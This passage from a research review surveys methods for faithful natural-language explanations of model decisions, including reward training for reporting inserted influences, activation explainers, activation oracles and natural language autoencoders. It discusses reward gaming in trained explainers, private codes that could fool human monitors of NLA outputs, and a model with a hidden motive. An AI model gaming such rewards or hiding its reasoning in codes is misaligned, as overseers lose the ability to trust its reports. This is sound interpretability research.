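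It is unclear how much of the gain comes from alignment, because the two aligned versions in the table used a controller that had learned to concentrate its attention on a few regions, and the rationalisation version did not. Without that extra training, strong alignment scored 62.2 and weak alignment 64.2. In the human ratings, weak alignment beat rationalisation by only five explanations out of 250.

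Both measures also reward sentences that people would write, so they measure plausibility. One of the paper's examples is better evidence of faithfulness. The controller attended to the car in front, and the aligned generators wrote that this car was moving slowly. The unaligned generator did not attend to it and wrote that the car was turning right.

Strong alignment ensures that the generator weights regions of the road scene as the controller does, while weak alignment only encourages this. Neither determines what the sentence says about a region. If a pedestrian is standing beside a stop sign, the controller may react to one while the generator, trained on human-written sentences, mentions the other. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier method that filters out attended regions with no effect on the controller's output, reducing the attended area by about 60%, but leave its use to future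 work. The controller also receives information about the car's motion and route, which the attention map does not show.

### Choosing between explanations

Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict model made the decision depend on the explanation, but its second network could predict the label from wording typical of that label. To prevent this, *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) generates an explanation for every possible label before choosing one.

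For each sentence pair in e-SNLI, three language models each write an explanation, one for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. In the simplest version, another network then scores the sentence pair with each explanation separately, and the label whose explanation scores highest becomes the answer. If this network ignored the explanations, all three scores would be equal, so the choice has to depend on them. The design was only slightly less accurate than a similar model that chose the label directly, labelling 90.7% of the test pairs correctly compared with 91.5%.

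Kumar and Talukdar ran two checks. In the first, they removed either the explanations or the sentence pair. In the second, they shuffled the explanations, so that each pair received explanations written for other pairs but for the same labels. The table shows the share of correct labels on validation data.

| Version | Normal input | No explanations | Explanations only | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
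| Reads all three explanations together | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Reads one at a time | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Reads one at a time, with extra training | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |

The version that read all three explanations together worked almost as well without them. The second version could not work without explanations, but it did almost as well with explanations of unrelated sentences as with the right ones. It apparently used the wording of each explanation only to identify which label the explanation was for, and then judged the sentence pair directly.

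For the third version, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than explanations of the same label from other pairs. Shuffling the explanations then reduced accuracy to about chance.

They acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain. For example, a shuffled explanation usually concerns different people and objects, so the network could learn to reject off-topic explanations and otherwise judge the sentence pair as before. A harder check would keep the topic but change the reason, for instance by replacing "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" with "A race track is usually in someone's yard". NILE's explanations also do not show why the network preferred one of them to the others.

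Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, built a longer chain called RExC. It has five steps:

1. Select the most important parts of the input, such as "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. Pass them to a model that generates common-sense statements.
3. Select the relevant statements, such as "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people".
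4. Write an explanation using these statements and the input.
5. Predict the answer from the explanation and the input.

RExC's explanations were much more plausible than those of earlier models. On the common-sense questions in CoS-E, raters gave them 87.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for WT5. RExC also answered more of the questions correctly (83.6% against 81.0%).

The link between explanation and answer in RExC is weaker than the diagram of steps suggests. The last step also uses the input, so RExC could answer without relying on the explanation. That step uses the activations behind the explanation instead of its words, and the activations may carry information that the words do not express.

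Majumder and colleagues tested whether the answer and the explanation responded to the same changes. Removing the parts of the input that mattered most to either one harmed the other more than removing random parts did. Adding noise to the input's internal representation disrupted both at about the same level. The researchers describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A rationalisation could also pass, because it may depend on the same words as the answer while misstating their role.

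### Adding highlights to the explanation

Highlights are easier to test than sentences, because researchers can delete the highlighted words and see whether the answer changes. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses highlights to guide written explanations. Its method, G-TEx, first trains a model to predict only labels and uses that model's attention weights to find the most important words. It then links these words in a graph. A model that generates both the answer and the explanation is given an extra layer, which passes information along the links.

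The researchers tested G-TEx with Atanasova and colleagues' insertion test. The table covers the inputs where at least one inserted word changed the answer. It shows how often at least one of the resulting explanations omitted the inserted word, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | No highlights | Highlighted words listed in the input | G-TEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 47.7% | 43.6% | 33.8% |
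| BART, e-SNLI | 57.7% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| T5, ComVE | 92.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| BART, ComVE | 91.1% | 90.2% | 87.9% |

G-TEx clearly helped on e-SNLI, more than listing the words did, but it left most of the problem unsolved on ComVE. The highlights also come from the model that predicts only labels. The model that writes the explanations learns a different combination of tasks and may reach its answers differently.

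### Asking the model to revise its explanation

Self-refinement requires no further training. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer a question, explain the answer, and then revise the explanation up to three times. Before each revision, the model received either its own written criticism of the explanation or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The researchers obtained the list by asking the model for it, using the model's attention weights, or calculating how sensitive the answer was to each word.

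| Explanations | Share that omitted an influential insertion |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.8% |
| Revised after written self-criticism | 47.6% |
| Revised with words named by the model | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from attention weights | 36.0% |
| Revised with words from the sensitivity calculation | 36.3% |

Wang and Atanasova infer from these results that models can themselves identify the important words. But the inputs were often only one or two short sentences, so any list of five content words had a fair chance of including the inserted one.

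The test also favours longer explanations, because it counts omissions but not needless mentions. The explanations became longer with each revision, and omissions fell. Length can't account for all of the improvement, since written self-criticism produced the longest explanations but a smaller improvement than the word lists.

Sun objects more broadly that self-refinement, and newer methods that train models to prefer explanations labelled as faithful, get their feedback or labels from a particular test. That test is only a proxy for agreement with the model's internal computation, and the choice of proxy matters. In Sun's chain-of-thought experiments, training on a test that removes knowledge from the model's parameters brought more consistent gains than training on tests that edit the text.

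In separate work on fact-checking, Sun guided models to explain their uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts between passages. Steering the model's attention towards those passages made the explanations more faithful, but people found those from a prompt-only version more helpful.

### Rewarding accurate reports

In the training that Cheah and colleagues reported in July 2026, each explanation of a question with an inserted word or phrase earned a reward of

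r = 1 if M = I, and otherwise 0,

where I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and M is 1 if the explanation mentioned it. Mentioning everything therefore earns no more than mentioning nothing if half of the insertions are influential, as the researchers arranged.

For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations of the same answer. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, made explanations with an above-average reward more likely. Some insertions were random words, such as "smilingly", and others were opinions favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B."

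The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. They held out two other tasks, ComVE and the general-knowledge questions in StrategyQA, to see whether the improvement would carry over. The table shows the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether a word influences the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

| Insertion and model | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
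|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

If half of the insertions are influential and both kinds of error are equally common, the share of correct reports is (1 + φ) / 2, where φ is the correlation. Under these assumptions, Llama's correlation of 0.664 means that about 83% of its explanations correctly indicated whether the inserted opinion was influential, compared with 50% for guessing.

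The highest score, 0.691, is for Qwen reporting the influence of opinions on the held-out tasks. Neither model learned to report the influence of random words on those tasks.

Results may be better for opinions because the model can compare its answer with the opinion. The opinion always favours a wrong answer, and the model has its own answer as input when it writes the explanation. It could follow the rule "mention the teacher if I agree with the teacher" and usually be right without any information about how it reached the answer, which it could not do with a random word. The paper does not test this.

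Training a model to report one kind of insertion did little to help it report the other. After training on random words, Llama's score for opinions rose only from 0.038 to 0.057 on the familiar tasks, and Qwen's from 0.058 to 0.069. After training on opinions, Llama's score for random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178, while Qwen's did not improve. The paper's text reports the 0.178 as transfer from random words to opinions and suggests that Llama had learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. The results table lists that score under the opposite direction, so it does not support the paper's suggestion.

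### Detecting an influence without stating it

To train models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answers, Cheah and colleagues used supervised training, showing the models the correct "yes" or "no" for each example. In the results table, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. The figures for Llama differ between the text and the table.

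But when these models had to explain their answers, they often gave generic explanations, for example that the word did not affect the decision. Training a model to answer questions about itself may therefore not be enough to make its explanations faithful.

### Checking for ways to game the reward

A model might earn the reward without explaining itself better. Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways this could happen, one of which was copying large parts of the question so that the explanation would include the inserted word. They measured the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the question and found no significant increase where the model had correctly mentioned an influential insertion.

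The other strategy was to write shorter explanations, which the trained models did, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the insertion needlessly, but Cheah and colleagues warn that they may also leave out context that people need to oversee the model.

These checks do not cover the meaning of the explanation. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one answer option made the model choose a different one, which said that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would go on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate". This explanation contradicts the model's answer, but it earned the reward because it contained "tutorially".

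The reward can also miss a good explanation. In another case, adding "smilingly" to the hypothesis that a model was doing a photo shoot ("A model is smilingly doing a shoot") changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "neutral". Before training, Qwen explained that the premise did not mention smiling. This explanation correctly identified the influence but received no reward because the program did not count "smiling" as a mention of "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave nearly the same explanation with the word "smilingly" and received the reward. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from repeating the exact word.

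### What a high score shows

The higher scores are evidence that explanations can become more informative about which insertions affect an answer. Such explanations are more faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, at least for insertions like those used in training. As with the supervised models, the scores do not show that the model based its explanations on its internal state.

It is also unclear whether the explanations match the decisions of the trained model or those of the model before training. Cheah and colleagues recorded the influence of each insertion before training and did not update these records as the model changed, so an insertion that once reversed the answer might no longer do so. They say that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old records. They did not measure this drift or whether training made the answers less accurate.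 For future work, they propose repeating the influence test at every training step, which would give clearer evidence.

The balanced test data also make the task easier than ordinary use, where few random words change an answer. Suppose a model mentions 77% of influential words and leaves out 77% of the others, which would give roughly Llama's score of 0.536 on balanced data. If only one word in 50 were influential, about 94% of the words it mentioned would not have changed its answer. The trained models may do better because they became more cautious about mentioning words, but a developer would need to test them with a realistic share of influential words.

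The reward also covers only factors that researchers think to insert. If a bank never varied the postcode during training, its model could keep using the postcode while citing the applicant's debts, with no loss of reward.

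## Describing a model's internal activations in words

Natural-XAI trains models on sentences that people wrote, which contain no information about the models themselves. In another approach, researchers measure a network's internal activations and train a language model to describe them in ordinary language.

### Three questions about a network

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call explainers, to answer three kinds of question about a target model.

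One kind of question is about what a feature represents. A feature is a direction in activation space, written as a list of numbers v. When the model's activations are h, the feature's strength is ⟨h, v⟩, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers in h and v and adding the results. If the strength is high for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once.

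Another kind of question concerned activation patching. For example, while the target processed "Paris is the capital of", the researchers could swap in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether the answer would change from France to Italy. The remaining questions concerned the input. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the target's answer would change without it.

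For each question q about a target M, an experiment or an automatic analysis supplies the correct answer T(M, q). Training minimises

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)],

which is small when the explainer gives the correct answers a high probability. If the question involves activations, the explainer receives the list of numbers in place of a word.

The outcome of an experiment is a fact about the target model, but the feature labels are less reliable because a language model wrote them from passages in which each feature was active. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label referred to technical terms about computation, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the explainer's descriptions that an automatic judge had scored at zero. Only about 28% were clear errors by the explainer,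 while about 44% of the zero scores were due to poor labels.

### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If A(E, M) is the accuracy of explainer E on target M after training, the hypothesis is that

A(M, M) > A(E, M)

for any other model E.

This is self-explanation only in a loose sense, because the target model stays fixed while a copy learns to explain it. Training makes the copy differ from the target. Keeping the target fixed avoids a problem in Cheah and colleagues' experiment, where training may have changed the decisions the model was learning to report.

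The table shows how well different explainers described Llama-3.1-8B. The feature score measures how similar a description was judged to be to the feature's official label. The score for full activations measures how well a description predicts where in a text the activation pattern occurs. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Features | Full activations |
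|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

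The 70-billion-parameter model has longer lists of activations than the target model, so it needed a conversion step to take the target's activations as input. Its feature score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained this step to align the two models' activations, so much of its disadvantage came from needing the conversion.

The two closest relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features as well as the model itself did. In a further test, Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 on its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on them. The hypothesis, taken literally, fails in these cases. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's, and that instruction tuning can matter more than a small mismatch in activations. Separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, so Qwen could still have the same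 concepts despite its near-zero similarity. The explainers' advantage on features may come from arranging activations as the target does, which a different model can also do.

Each model did have an advantage when explaining itself in the other two tasks. The scores are the percentage of outcomes the explainer predicted exactly.

| Target | Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
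| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

One model being better at explaining in general cannot account for this pattern, but the researchers tested no close relatives on these tasks. It is also doubtful that the advantage came from reading activations. When the researchers withheld the activations, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of the outcomes for itself, more than Llama did with the activations. A copy of the target may process the question as the target would, so it can predict what the target would answer without a hint by answering the question again. This is closer to repeating a decision than to observing one, and a different model cannot do it as well.

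Li and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Binder and colleagues and by Plunkett and colleagues, which argue that models may use privileged access to describe patterns in their own outputs. The central dispute is whether models draw on their internals or have only learned which answers usually go with which questions. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped observers slightly more than outside explanations did, but this does not settle the dispute either.

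Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiment is harder to explain by outside knowledge. Lindsey found that models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The model cannot learn of such a concept by reading its prompt. However, models do not report these concepts reliably, and reporting a concept is easier than reporting how it affected a decision.

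### Activation oracles

Li and colleagues' explainers answer a few fixed types of question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know, for instance because they gave the other model a hidden instruction.

A question can prompt the oracle to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes in wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it invented a reason about making a brand name memorable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways but reported only marginal gains in ability.

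An oracle's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp's *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on naming a secret word that researchers had trained into a model. The oracles' numerical confidence ratings were no use in telling right answers from wrong ones. When an oracle had to answer in free text, the level of agreement among twenty answers to the same question was a better guide.

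A more basic objection is text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a reader trained to predict words near an activation may restate the text the model is processing. Its answer could then be correct without revealing anything the model had inferred from that text. Secret words are a useful test because they do not appear in the text.

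### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no questions and no human explanations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and back again, using two modified copies of the target model:

1. Run the target on a text and record its activations h at one word and one layer.
2. Give h to one copy, the activation verbaliser, in place of a word in a fixed prompt. The verbaliser writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
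3. Give only z to the other copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), which estimates the original activations.
4. Adjust both copies to make the estimate more accurate, leaving the target unchanged.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original activations and the estimate:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor can learn directly from this loss, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, as Hendricks and colleagues' bird network did. The verbaliser's reward for each explanation z is −‖h − AR(z)‖².

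Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive activations in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before the reconstruction training. A penalty then kept the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style.

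They report success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

### Changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The NLA's explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model had planned the rhyme.

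To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between the two, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. They made this change only at the line break. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time the edit worked as intended. One new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse." Others were garbled.

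The experiment shows that the text identified activations that influence the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change to the activations might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief. However, they could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public service, and the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

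Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such activations affect the answer but question whether they are a belief, because the activations could also represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not require true sentences

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that describes a state as occurring with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations, in which case the claim about the decision could be false without lowering the score.

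Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point. Suppose that a verbaliser consistently swapped "rabbit" and "mouse", and the reconstructor swapped them back. If π is the swap, then

AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z),

so the reconstruction would be exactly as good, but every human reader would be misled. No reconstruction score can rule this out.

The initial training on readable guesses makes such codes less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so their NLAs probably do not rely on a private code. In Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), however, private codes appeared in all five standard training runs on artificial texts. Dingeto also changed individual claims in the explanations from a released NLA and found that the reconstruction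 depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

Invented details are a more immediate problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and reached an FVE of about 0.75, close to Anthropic's results for its released NLAs. They also reproduced the method's usefulness, as a judge who saw only the explanations could answer 78–84% of classification questions about the original texts. But 78–84% of the explanations' claims either had no support in the texts or contradicted them. The figure was 76–93% for Anthropic's four released NLAs. One explanation gave a singer several false names instead of his real one.

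These figures measure agreement with the text, not with the model's computation. A correct report that the model planned to write "rabbit" would probably count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. Most of the errors Lek and colleagues describe are different, though, and readers have little reason to trust an NLA's claims about plans when it invents names.

The explanations do not become more truthful as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one NLA from Claude's ordinary guesses and another from deliberately false ones. They reached similar FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68. By the end of training, 7.6% of the first NLA's claims fitted the text, down from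 21% at the start, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Even the false explanations usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough to reconstruct much of the activation.

Their model was small, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to Zhang and Turner, about 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. This fits Anthropic's advice to read the explanations for recurring themes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recommends checking any finding by other means.

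The result also depends on the layer, because an NLA reads only one and the relevant information may be in another. In a test on a model with a hidden motive, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers. This helped it report concepts that researchers had injected early in the network, but did not make it better at telling whether a hint had caused a wrong answer.

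### Whether the descriptions explain decisions

Hints make a good test because the text alone does not show whether a hint changed the answer. Denamganaï found in two models that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could detect the hint's influence. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little from them about its influence. Activation oracles did not solve the problem either.

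Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe suggests instead that, at least in the models tested, the information is present but the verbaliser leaves it out. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that an explainer can learn to predict a hint's effect when training rewards that prediction. Training for reconstruction rewards whatever identifies the activation, and the reason for a decision may contribute very little to that activation.

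The explanations also do badly on simulatability. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor estimated whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour, using a transcript and, optionally, an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. According to Bazzani and Mossing, several such tools, including NLAs, gave no improvement over the transcript alone. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that better reconstruction of activations need not mean better reconstruction of behaviour.

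NLAs have been more useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

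In the hidden-motive test, an automated investigator without access to the training data found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses NLAs to describe how a slightly modified model's activations differ from the original's. These descriptions revealed the secret word in most of the models tested.

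### Comparison with Natural-XAI

Natural-XAI judges explanations against a person's reason for the correct answer. Li and colleagues judge them against the outcomes of experiments, a much better standard for faithfulness because a false prediction about the target counts as an error. NLAs fall between the two. Their standard is the activation itself, but the sentences only have to contain enough information to reconstruct it, and their style comes from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

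The two approaches also serve different people. A patient or loan applicant can read a self-explanation that comes with a decision. Developers and researchers are the main users of NLAs, which require access to activations that companies rarely give to outsiders. An NLA also describes the model's state at one word rather than the whole decision. It produces up to about 500 words and word fragments for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every word of a long transcript. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can try NLAs on two open models, but the site does not help someone whose bank uses a different model.

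Activation-based methods offer a partial answer to Camburu and Akata's question about tasks where nobody knows the reasons. Researchers could train a model to describe the activations of a network that predicts which molecules will kill a bacterium. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information in a network may be impossible to put into words, but chemists could treat any description as a hypothesis to test. If it mentioned a ring of atoms, they could alter the ring in the input and see whether the prediction changed.
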